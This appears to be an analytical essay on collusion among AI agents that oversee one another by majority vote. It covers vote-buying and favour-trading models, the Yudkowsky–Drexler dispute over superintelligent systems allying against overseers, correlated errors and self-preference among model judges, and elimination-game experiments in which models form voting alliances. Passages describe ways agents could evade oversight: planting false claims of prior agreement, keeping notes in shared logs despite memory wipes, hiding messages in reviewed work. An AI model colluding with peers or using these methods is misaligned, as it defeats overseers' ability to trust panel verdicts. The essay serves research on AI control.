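A briber who can't offer a separate reward for decisive votes can still make voters believe their votes are less likely to be decisive. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader convicted of jury tampering. According to a witness, Hoffa apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. Jurors who believe this expect the verdict to go Hoffa's way anyway, so they have less reason to hold out for a high price.

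The paper considers three voters whose private losses from a bad decision each lie between 0 and 1. Offering all three a little over 8/27 each, or about 0.89 in total, guarantees approval. By the same reasoning, bribing only two would take 1 each, or 2 in total, because the third would vote no, making each bribed vote much more likely to matter. On a panel of AI agents, a false message that the others have already agreed might have the same effect as bribing all three.

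### Favours over repeated rounds

If A and B want different things, they may trade votes over time. B approves A's bad change today and loses c, which covers the risk of exposure and the reward for honesty that B gives up. In the next round, A returns the favour, which is worth r to B. The partners keep alternating, and if either refuses, the trading stops for good.

Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the agent is impatient or if the panel may not meet again. An agent whose turn it is to do a favour compares refusing, which is worth 0 from then on, with continuing:

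$$-c + \delta r - \delta^2 c + \delta^3 r - \cdots = \frac{-c + \delta r}{1-\delta^2}.$$

Continuing is worthwhile if δ is at least c/r. If an agent loses 4 by doing a favour and gains 10 by receiving one, it has to value the next round at least 40% as much as the present one. If both agents know which round is the last, in theory they never trade favours. Neither has a reason to do a favour in the last round, so neither has a reason to do one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

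An agent can punish its partner for defecting only if it knows about the defection. In a trio where agents vote on their own changes, this is easy to find out even with a secret ballot. For example, A promises to vote for B's bad change. B votes for it and C predictably votes against it, so if the change fails, A must have broken the promise. A secret ballot protects a trio much better from outside bribers than from its own members.

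Patience doesn't always favour collusion. Return to the pact with g = 10, L = 40, h = 3 and q = 0.1, and suppose that exposure also costs an agent its seat. Let V be the value of colluding in every round. Then

$$V = (1-q)(g + \delta V) - qL, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{5}{1-0.9\,\delta}.$$

Honest voting in every round is worth 3/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and colluding about 26, even though colluding yields 5 in a single round and honesty only 3. A patient agent loses more from exposure because it also loses its future gains from honest voting. With these numbers, honesty is better once δ exceeds about 0.87. An overseer who regularly replaces the whole panel may therefore break up vote trading but weaken the threat of losing a seat.

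Agents that keep no memory between cases can't repay favours or hold grudges, so they can't sustain vote trading. They can still side together when both gain from the same verdict, because each benefits within that case. Wiping the agents' memories also won't prevent vote trading if they can leave notes in a shared log or in code comments.

Random juries make it harder for agents to know whom they are facing. An agent that meets a stranger each time can't single out the partner that cheated it. But Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that cooperation can survive among strangers if anyone who meets a cheater starts cheating everyone. This deters betrayal because the cheating would spread through the population and eventually reach the agent that began it. Agents must be patient and at least remember their own experience.

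Two copies of the same model might be able to coordinate without remembering past interactions, knowing each other's names or exchanging messages, if each reasons that the other will make the same decision it does.

### The dispute over more capable systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks sufficiently advanced AI systems will coordinate in roughly this way. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that twenty superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. He thinks playing such systems off against each other would stop working once they could reason about one another's code.

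In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that designs nanotechnology secretly wants to make staples. The overseer has another AI check the designs, and that AI secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves them, even though the two never exchanged promises. In the profit condition, g is then enormous and q is close to zero, and the deal needs no outside enforcement.

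K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputes that such collusion is inevitable. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that collusion becomes fragile when an overseer combines many systems with different knowledge, histories and roles. In a 2022 restatement, he stressed that this is a claim about what is possible. It requires only that some arrangement of untrusted systems can resist collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute it.

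Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier. A panel of three meets several of them:

| Condition that favours collusion | On a panel of three with majority rule |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Only two have to agree |
| Collusion works without everyone | The third vote can't stop it |
| Similar actors | Depends on the models, and copies are the extreme case |
| Free communication | Depends on the channels that the overseer leaves open |
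| Repeated decisions with visible actions | True of a fixed trio that sees its votes |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Likely if the agents know the rules |

Drexler's case for optimism relies on several independent critics, any one of which might disrupt a deception by pointing it out. It therefore doesn't cover the ordinary trio under majority rule, where A and B outvote the critic. The argument applies only if someone acts on a lone dissent, which follows from the vote count without any experiment.

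Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether the systems would gain by siding with each other. Drexler wants to give them opposing jobs, such as proposing a plan and finding its faults. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require the systems to share a goal, because two systems that want entirely different things can still both prefer half the resources to being shut down. They would have nothing to trade only if their goals were exactly opposed. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* also argues that systems with different goals would ally, but doesn't assume that they can inspect each other's code.

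In ordinary work the stakes are much smaller than half the universe, and researchers can directly test the premise that a model trained for an opposing role behaves like an opponent. They can reward a critic for each real fault it finds, let the author offer it something to keep quiet, and raise the offer until the critic accepts.

The agents must also keep any deal they make. Yudkowsky's designer needs a checker that can verify its commitment, and the essay states that this excludes human-level intelligences. Skill at mathematics is not enough, because proving theorems is different from predicting what a large neural network will do. Researchers can give one agent another's instructions, code or internal weights, then measure how well it predicts the other's votes and whether the prediction changes its own vote. If agents get much better at predicting each other's votes from one generation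 of models to the next, the premise becomes more plausible.

Drexler proposes restricting how the systems communicate, but a judge has to read the work it judges, so the work's author always has one channel to the judge. In a second version of Yudkowsky's example, the designer uses that channel by hiding in its design the code for a new superintelligence that would visibly divide the universe between designer and checker. Tests can measure how much hidden information gets through a particular channel between particular models, but they can't establish that a more capable pair would find no other way to use the channel.

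Diversity is easier to measure. Drexler's argument needs systems that really differ, and different brand names don't guarantee this. Kohli found that nine judges carried only about two votes' worth of information. But that result concerns shared mistakes, and two models that make the same mistakes may still refuse to collude.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler returns to the argument and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent system. Nobody can yet test this by experiment. In a 2022 exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky accepted that people might get relatively weak systems not to cooperate, but doubted that such systems could do enough to prevent a disaster caused by stronger ones. Drexler replied that systems limited to bounded tasks could still excel at engineering, planning and searching for weaknesses, and so help build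 defences in advance.

The behaviour of a panel of today's models, whether honest or corrupt, therefore refutes neither Yudkowsky nor Drexler. Researchers would learn more by measuring how large a reward for reporting is needed to break a standard pact, and repeating the test on each new generation of models. If the required reward rose steeply even among models with different training and opposing roles, Drexler's position would become harder to defend. If it stayed flat, that would count against Yudkowsky's position, though less strongly, because a capable model might recognise the test and report its partner for that reason alone.

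## Agents that vote alike without an agreement

Two agents on a panel of three can decide every verdict if they are right and wrong about the same cases, even when they never exchange a reward, a promise or a message.

The classic argument for majority voting assumes that voters don't overlap in this way. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785, and it is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two verdicts, and each is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a larger odd-numbered jury is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the verdict worse. A majority of three is right with probability

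$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

Three judges that are each right 80% of the time therefore reach the right verdict in 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6% of cases. Five would reach it in 94.2%.

Now suppose A and B are copies that always cast the same vote. C's vote then never changes a verdict, so the panel is right only when A is, which is 80% of the time, even if C never makes a mistake. If A and B share one judgement on a random half of the cases and judge the rest independently, the panel is right 84.8% of the time, so it loses half the benefit of independent voting.

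### Four causes of agreement

Accurate judges agree often simply because they are right. Two independent judges with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of cases. Agreement beyond that level can have several causes:

| Cause | Votes it predicts | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same training | Related models fail together on certain kinds of case, even when they can't see one another's votes | A pact, if the shared bias favours the models' own work |
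| Same evidence | Most judges fail on the same hard or misleading cases, whoever gains | Same training, if all judges always read the same material |
| Imitation of a visible majority | Later voters follow earlier ones, and agreement falls when the overseer hides the votes | A pact whose partners watch each other's votes |
| A pact | Partners agree most where they have something to gain, even when votes are hidden | Same training, if the partners always gain from the same kind of verdict |

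Even an overseer who knows every correct answer can't distinguish a pact from a shared blind spot just by counting how often two agents are both right, both wrong, or split. On an honest panel, agents A and B might each be right 80% of the time and share one judgement on half the cases. On a second panel, A and B might work independently and each judge 90% of cases correctly, but have a pact to give the wrong verdict on one case in nine. On both panels, A and B are both right in 72% of cases, both wrong in 12%, and split in 16%.

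The two panels differ only in which cases A and B get wrong together. Under the pact, most of those shared errors are in cases where the partners gain, and an overseer can check for this using cases with known answers. An overseer who doesn't know what the partners want can easily miss the pattern.

### Models trained alike

Models from different companies learn from overlapping data, so a panel that mixes them may still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On the leaderboards, which use multiple-choice questions, the study counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because accurate models would otherwise agree just by being right. On one leaderboard, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option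 question would match a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that sharing a developer or an architecture made models' errors more alike, but that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that the judges share.

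This measure doesn't work for votes to approve or reject, because two judges that are both wrong always agree. For those votes, the overseer needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case. Two independent judges that each err 20% of the time would both be wrong in 4% of cases.

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had 13 open-weight models score AI-written answers from three datasets. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on the third. These figures overstate shared error, because the scores of good models also rise and fall together with the quality of the answers. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each model's score was close to a reference rating. On two of the datasets, the correlation between models on this measure was between 0.45 and 0.53.

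If every pair of N judges has the same correlation γ, averaging their scores reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\gamma}.$$

With γ at 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges cannot raise that number above 1/γ, which is 2. The formula applies to averaged scores and not directly to majority votes, but Kohli's nine judges fit the same pattern, since they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

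### Eight model reviewers against human ones

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared panels of up to eight models from different families with human reviewers. They used 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, along with the recorded human reviews and decisions.

Each model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Wei and colleagues found that all eight models' reviews together still left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

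They also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

This study measures the models' errors against human opinion, which isn't always right. If human reviewers share a mistaken taste, a model that doesn't share it appears to be in error. The main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for problems that only the models found, as Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out. The 33–47% figure is therefore good evidence that models and people notice different things, but weaker evidence that people notice more. The higher correlation among the models' errors is harder to dismiss, although a taste that all the models share and humans lack would produce it even if the models were right.

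*CMU Paper Reviewer*, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, also found that AI reviewers were individually skilled but alike. Of the points raised by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 82% to 86% were correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewers and 79% for the lowest-rated. Together, the three models criticised most of the parts of a paper that humans criticised, but made only about half of the humans' specific criticisms. The models' criticisms also overlapped with one another far more than the humans' did.

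An outsider can influence several votes at once, without bribing anyone, when the agents share the same tastes. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If a change of style wins A's vote, it will probably win the vote of A's copy too.

### Hard cases and shared evidence

Judges can also fail together because some cases are harder than others. Suppose every judge gets the easy half of the cases right and has a 60% chance on each of the hard ones. Each judge is right 80% of the time overall, and no judge influences another. But a majority of three is right on only 64.8% of the hard cases, so the panel is right 82.4% of the time overall, instead of the 89.6% expected if the judges' errors were independent across all cases.

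In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) argues that question difficulty explains most shared failure. Across 27,842 questions, the median agreement between models was 0.498 after adjusting for chance. Once Zinner also adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is close to zero. In a separate test of ten models, a small amount of shared failure across model families remained.

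This result suggests that shared mistakes don't always come from shared training. It doesn't rule shared training out, because this kind of adjustment estimates a question's difficulty from how often the models fail it, and so would count a blind spot common to nearly all models as difficulty. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of voting even when difficulty causes them. In the example above, the judges would show no correlation after this adjustment, yet voting adds only 2.4 points to their accuracy.

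Judges on a panel usually also read the same prompt and the same files. In a follow-up working paper, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), Zinner gave eight models damaged records to repair. Either all eight received the same damaged version of a record, or each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. The average failure rate was nearly the same in both cases, at 59.2% with separate versions and 59.9% with a shared one. But the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The study didn't meet its preset standard for confirming the effect, so the size of the increase is uncertain. It still illustrates how an overseer who tests judges one at a time could miss failures they share.

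Wei and colleagues also changed the evidence while keeping the judges the same. According to Newsroom America, nine models recommended whether to accept each paper after reading its reviews. All nine went against the conference's real decision on 11.2% of the papers when the reviews were written by AI, and on 5.8% when they were the original human reviews. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, because the conference had those reviews when it made its decision. Still, one set of misleading reviews can lead all nine models to vote against the real decision.

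### Judges that favour their own model

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves. It is the effect of shared training that is easiest to mistake for an agreement. Acharya and colleagues list it among the well-documented biases of model judges.

Excluding an author from the vote doesn't remove the bias towards its work when a copy of the author is on the panel. Suppose A and B are copies, and B reviews code that A wrote. The code follows B's own habits, so B is more likely to approve it. Code from a third agent, C, looks less familiar to both. Over time, A and B approve each other's work and reject C's, just as they would if they were trading favours, although neither expects anything in return.

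The same record could also be fair. If 90% of the changes from A and B are sound and only 70% of C's are, accurate judges will approve changes from A and B 20 percentage points more often than C's. Only a larger gap suggests bias, so the overseer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the panel.

Hiding the authors' names may not help, because a judge can respond to style. An overseer could have C's rejected code rewritten in the style of A and B without changing what it does. If A and B then approve it, style probably mattered. That wouldn't prove that they had an agreement, because self-preference could also cause the change.

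### Combining scores when some judges are faulty

Acharya and colleagues tested whether a better way of combining scores could protect a panel from bad judges. One extreme score can move an average a long way, so they used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single number, this is the ordinary median. For scores of 7, 7 and 1, the average is 5 and the median is 7.

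The method was tested on panels of three judges by replacing some of their scores with false ones. In one test, 30% of the scores were replaced with random combinations of the highest and lowest marks. A panel of small models had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. When no scores were false, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's.

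This protection depends on at most one of the three judges being wrong on a given case. If two judges give identical scores, the geometric median equals their score, whatever the third judge's score. With two wrong scores of 1 and a correct score of 7, the average is 3 and the median is 1. The median therefore protects the panel from one faulty judge but gives complete control to two judges that make the same error, whereas an average leaves the third judge some influence.

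Two judges can end up with identical scores for trivial reasons. In the data that Acharya and colleagues released, a reply that the scoring software can't parse counts as zero on every measure. This happened to 33% of the smallest model's replies on one multilingual dataset. Two small models that both gave unreadable replies to the same foreign-language prompt would look as if they were deliberately giving low scores together.

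### Following a visible majority

Agents that can see one another's votes may also agree because they follow the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, measured how strongly models follow a majority when neither of two options is better. Each agent began with a random opinion. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw what all the others currently favoured and chose again.

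Let m be the average opinion, which is 1 if everyone favours the first option and −1 if everyone favours the second. The chance that an agent chose the first option closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost always joins the majority. The curve fitted all ten models they tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

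Most models followed the majority less strongly as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became practically unattainable beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. All of these models are far behind current ones, and the more capable models in the study could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

A panel of three is well below those limits. The study didn't measure groups that small, but if the same curve applies, a voter that sees the other two agree will join them 88% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 3.75, as in the theoretical curve that GPT-4 Turbo matched.

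The options in this experiment were equally good, so following the majority was harmless, and the results can't show that a judge would abandon a correct verdict. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints that suggest the same mechanism can lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

Imitation can also be sensible. Suppose C reads a change and concludes it is faulty. If sound and faulty changes are equally common and C is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 that the change is faulty. C then sees that A and B, who are equally accurate, have both approved it. If they judged independently, their votes favour approval by 16 to 1, which combined with C's own reading leaves odds of 4 to 1 that the change is sound. But if A and B are copies, their two votes count as one and exactly cancel C's evidence.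 C should therefore defer to the pair only if it has reason to think they judged separately.

Imitation can also build up over many encounters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same word. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters and didn't know they belonged to a group. Some populations settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured, according to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that took part in the study. If agents on a panel form voting habits this way, hiding the votes later won't immediately remove the habits, and the remaining agreement could look like a pact.

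People on committees also converge without necessarily getting closer to the truth. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an experiment with grant reviewers in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. Similarly, the models in the study by Wei and colleagues gave closer ratings after reading one another's reviews, but their ratings agreed no better with human ratings.

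### What a unanimous verdict is worth

How much an overseer should trust a 3–0 vote depends on how the agents came to agree. In each of these panels, every judge's own reading is right 80% of the time:

| Panel | Share of verdicts that are 3–0 | 3–0 verdicts that are right | 2–1 verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent judges | 52% | 98.5% | 80% |
| A and B are copies, C is independent | 68% | 94.1% | 50% |
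| C follows A and B whenever they agree | 68% | 94.1% | 80% |
| B always follows A, and C follows both | 100% | 80% | None occur |

The panel whose members agree most often has the least reliable unanimous verdicts, and no agents on any of these panels have made a pact. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that a coalition exists or that the verdict is correct.

When C disagrees with A and B, C is right half the time, because A and B are copies that count as one independent judgement and all three agents are equally accurate. But an overseer who ranks agents by how often they vote with the majority would give A and B 100% and C only 68%. Replacing C for its low score would remove the only independent check on A and B. If the overseer knows that A and B are copies, it makes more sense to treat a 2–1 vote against C as a tie and have someone else decide the case.

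## Experiments in which models vote one another out

The most direct evidence on whether language models join forces against another agent comes from games in which several models talk, form alliances and vote out one player each round until only a few are left.

*Elimination Game Benchmark* (2025), an early version by the GitHub user lechmazur, had eight models play until two remained, and the eliminated players then chose the winner. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) ran a similar game with seven players. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) included two elimination games, Survivor and Dead Last, among its 22 social games. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), larger groups had the shared task of reducing their own size by vote. Two related games use votes for other purposes. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025),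 models proposed legal rules and voted on them, and in *Who's the Impostor?* (Fu, 2025), they voted on which player had a different secret word.

| Game | Players | Voting rule | Talk before the vote | Models | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination Game | 8 | Most votes removes a player; the eliminated players decide between the last two | One public statement, then three short private exchanges in pairs | 24 | About 1,200 |
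| Agent Island | 7 | Most votes removes a player; the eliminated players decide between the last two | Each player picks another for a private talk, then all give speeches | 49 | 999 |
| Survivor (SocialGym) | 6 | Most votes removes a player; the eliminated players choose among the last three | Open discussion | 10 | 90 |
| Dead Last (SocialGym) | 6 | A strict majority removes a player; the last three share 100 points only if all propose the same split | Open discussion | 10 | 150 |
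| Exclusion game | 9, 12 or 25 | About two-thirds of the votes removes a player | Each agent sends its vote and a message to two peers of its choice | 3 to 5 | 50 per set-up |
| NomicLaw | 5 copies or 10 different models | The proposal with the most votes wins | None in private; everyone sees all proposals, arguments and votes | 10 | 40 with copies, 24 mixed |
| Impostor Game | 4 | Players vote for the suspected impostor | Each player describes its word | 9 | 90,720 |

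### An alliance from start to finish

Murphy published excerpts from one Agent Island game in which an alliance formed, took control and then turned on one of its members. The players had random four-letter names, so they couldn't see which model they were talking to. In the first round, XTFR and ZJLW privately agreed not to vote for each other and to target whoever gave the weakest speech. By the third round, five players were left and XTFR had reached a similar understanding with PXBB.

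A fourth player, QSZX, then pointed out that XTFR and PXBB were using nearly identical phrases, and accused them of coordinating. PXBB had just told the group that the two had agreed on what to vote against, so the accusation was well founded. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW voted QSZX out, and all three gave the accusation as a reason.

QSZX's ally FDDZ was voted out in the next round, which left only the three allies, XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW. XTFR had kept its pact with ZJLW while there was someone else to vote out, but now it joined PXBB in removing ZJLW. PXBB then won the final vote.

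This is one game out of 999, and the players' stated reasons may not be their real ones. But the game shows a difficulty with relying on the outvoted agent to raise the alarm. QSZX's accusation was correct, and it gave the majority a respectable reason to remove QSZX.

Some players in the Elimination Game made arguments similar to those in the theory of self-enforcing coalitions. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trying to break up a rival alliance, warned one of its three members that "someone becomes expendable once I'm gone". The same model wrote in another message that in an alliance of four, "someone must be fourth in that hierarchy". Other messages were much less astute, and a few players proposed voting against someone who had already left.

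Quotes like these give a poor picture of how models usually play. lechmazur presents them as entertaining samples. *A Game of Bots* (2025), a blog post about the game's logs, suggests drawing 100 messages at random and asking a language model to pick the three scariest.

Agent Island used newer models than the Elimination Game, and its results show large differences in skill. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while an average player would win one in seven. To win, a player has to survive five rounds of voting and then gain the support of players it may have helped to remove.

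### Whether models vote as they promise

To see whether players' votes followed their promises, He and colleagues compared what players said in Survivor and Dead Last with how they voted next. They used a language model to search 4,769 speeches for declarations of an alliance with a named player and calls for everyone to vote against a named player. They checked 40 of the model's less obvious labels by hand and confirmed 34.

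A player that called for a vote against someone voted against that player itself 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The other players cast 65% of their votes against the named player, compared with 24% by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive of the ten models. After its first call for a vote against a player, the others cast 74% of their votes against that player, who was eliminated 69% of the time.

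When weak models didn't vote to remove the player they had proposed, they often chose someone nobody had named. Strong models switched to another player's target when their own proposal lost support, which is sensible in a game where scattered votes achieve little.

He et al. counted a declared alliance as kept if the model that declared it did not vote against its ally in its next vote. GPT-5-mini kept 98% of its 322 declared alliances, while the other models kept between 79% and 92%. Together, the ten models kept about 92%, or 87% excluding GPT-5-mini.

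These figures are less impressive given that random voting would produce 73%, because a vote against anyone but the ally counts as keeping the promise. Players still voted against a declared ally only about 8% of the time, compared with the 27% expected by chance. But the test covers only the next vote, so XTFR would have counted as keeping its alliance with ZJLW in every round until it removed ZJLW.

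He and colleagues also replayed the games without the discussion phase, using the same models in the same seats. In Survivor, the share of votes that went to the eliminated player fell from 78% to 62%. Random voting would give 55%, because the player with the most votes is the one eliminated. In Dead Last, the share of finals in which all three survivors proposed the same split fell from 40% to 2%. The split needs all three survivors, so no two of them can shut out the third.

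Removing discussion might hurt only because models lose a chance to reason before they vote. He and colleagues tested this in Werewolves, a game in which villagers try to vote out the werewolves hidden among them. The werewolves won 56% of games with discussion, 73% without it, and 69% when each player could instead write out its reasoning in private. Most of the benefit villagers got from discussion therefore came from what other players told them. The team didn't run this control in the two elimination games, but the loss of coordination there probably has the same cause.

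These results come from small or older models, and the two elimination games were among the least reliable for ranking them. In Survivor, when the same deal was played twice with discussion, the winners differed 73% of the time. The voting patterns are better evidence than the outcomes of individual games.

### Votes for models from the same provider

Voters in Agent Island's final vote have already been eliminated and can't win, so it resembles judging more than the elimination votes do. Murphy used it to test whether models favour others from the same provider, meaning the company that developed them. The analysis covered only finals between models from two different providers, and adjusted for how popular each provider's finalists were in general. Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8 points).

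| Finalist's provider | Extra support from same-provider voters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | Below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.178 |

Only the OpenAI effect is clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimates for the other providers are too uncertain to show whether their models have no such preference or a weaker one.

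The voters didn't know which companies had made the finalists, so they can't have voted for a company's name. They may have preferred a familiar style, as judges that favour their own output do, or a way of playing that resembled their own, or they may have formed alliances with related models earlier in the game. Murphy's estimate doesn't separate these explanations. It also covers only related models, not copies of the same model, because no model appeared twice in the same game.

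A preference of this size would bias a panel of three without controlling it. Suppose two judges share a provider with one of two equally good candidates, and each votes for that candidate 58.3% of the time instead of 50%. If the third judge is neutral and all three vote independently, the candidate wins 58.3% of the time. If the two judges instead agreed to always vote for that candidate, it would win 100% of the time.

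Visible labels can have a much larger effect. In the exclusion game, Del Giudice and colleagues told some groups which family of models each agent came from, such as Gemma or Qwen. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained by protecting its own family. Each group had 20 rounds, or 30 if it started with 25 agents, to shrink to the size its smallest family had been at the start.

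To remove an agent, the group had to give it more votes than any other agent and at least two-thirds of the total, rounded down. The threshold was six votes in a group of nine, eight in a group of 12 and 16 in a group of 25. It fell as the group shrank, and two votes were enough once three agents remained. In a group of nine with three agents from each of three families, two families together had exactly the six votes they needed to remove a member of the third.

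Del Giudice and colleagues linked two agents whenever one adopted a vote that the other had sent it. They then divided this network into clusters and compared the clusters with the families. Their score is near 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly:

| What agents could see in the exclusion game | Match between clusters and families |
|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.55 to 0.76 |
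| Shuffled family labels | 0.55 to 0.69, with the false labels |

The agents thus grouped themselves by the family names they were told, even when those names were false. They also grouped themselves by meaningless labels. When the researchers replaced the family names with colours and shuffled them in groups of 12, the clusters matched the colours with a score of at least 0.72 and the real families with a score of about zero.

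This need not be loyalty, because a shared label is an easy way to choose whom to contact and whom to target when nothing else distinguishes the candidates and an agent can message only two peers. But if the agents were using labels to coordinate, it worked badly. Labels reduced the success rate by 11% in groups of nine and by 39% in groups of 12. No labelled group of 25 finished in time, though only eight of 100 unlabelled groups of that size did.

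These results can be reconciled with Agent Island, where models favoured their own provider without any labels, if hidden similarity has a small effect on votes and a visible label has a large one. Del Giudice and colleagues found some support for this in a separate test. Even without labels, messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, but this hardly changed whose votes it was likely to adopt.

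NomicLaw gives weaker evidence about copies of one model. Players earned 10 points when their proposed rule won and 5 when the vote was tied or undecided. Hota and Jokinen report that an agent returned a vote it had received in the previous round 45% of the time among five copies, but only 16% of the time among ten different models. Part of this gap comes from group size, since an agent voting at random would return a particular vote about one time in five among five agents and one time in ten among ten. The copies still returned votes more often than chance, but each model played each scenario with its copies only once.

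Group size fully explains another difference that Hota and Jokinen attribute to closer support among copies. They divided votes cast by possible links between agents and got 0.25 for the copies and 0.11 for the mixed groups. Each agent casts one vote and can support any of the others, so the ratio is always 1/4 for five agents and 1/9 for ten, however they vote.

The study's definition of a bloc can also include agents that aren't allied. An agent belongs to the bloc if it votes for the winning proposal, which it may do because it thinks the proposal is good. By this measure, blocs were about equally stable in groups of copies of one model and in groups of different models. After first joining the winning side, agents stayed with it for 53% of the remaining rounds in groups of copies and 55% in mixed groups.

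### Votes against a hidden opponent

In the Impostor Game, a majority is supposed to side against one player. Three of the four players have the same secret word, and the fourth, the impostor, has a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Fu found that impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of the time, depending on the model.

Fu also reports that coalitions were more effective when their members were more central in the network of votes, with a correlation of about 0.87. The size of the correlation is hard to interpret because both measures probably depend on the same votes. More surprisingly, players did worse when they knew about their teams than when they didn't.

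An honest majority has to identify its target before it can coordinate, and many models are bad at identifying it. *SocialGrid* (2026) analysed 64,184 votes by honest players in another impostor game and found that their accuracy was close to chance. A common mistake was to trust the impostor because it kept completing its tasks. But in the Werewolves games run by He and colleagues, villagers played by GPT-5-mini cast 77% of their votes against a Werewolf, compared with the 39% expected by chance. The four smallest models did no better than chance.

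Poor results in these games should not reassure an overseer worried about collusion. Two agents that want to outvote a third don't have to discover who it is or what it believes. If anything, being bad at spotting hidden opponents would make the honest third agent less likely to notice that the other two are colluding.

### What a three-player test would have to measure

The elimination games show that language models can form voting alliances, keep them for a time and use them to remove other players when winning requires it. Later work made this evidence much firmer than the Elimination Game alone could. Murphy measured favouritism between related models, He and colleagues compared promises with chance and removed the discussion, and Del Giudice and colleagues changed the labels while keeping the task the same.

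None of this shows that models would form such alliances when overseeing one another. The rules reward elimination, so a player that refused to vote anyone out would be playing badly. XTFR and PXBB formed a coalition but didn't collude, because their task was to vote players out. They also had no correct verdict to falsify. The exclusion game removes the individual reward, but it still instructs the agents to remove one another.

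An overseer can learn little even from the last elimination vote, the part of these games that most resembles a panel. In Agent Island and the Elimination Game, three players take part in that vote, and any two can remove the third. But each player must name one of the other two. If all three chose at random, two of them would name the same player in six of the eight possible combinations, or 75% of the time. A forced vote therefore produces many two-to-one majorities without any alliance.

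A closer test would have three agents review one another's work when the experimenters already know which pieces are sound. The agents would earn nothing for removing anyone and could approve every sound piece. They could also recommend replacing a member, but the task would never require it. How often they did so would help show how inclined they are to remove one another without a reward or a requirement.

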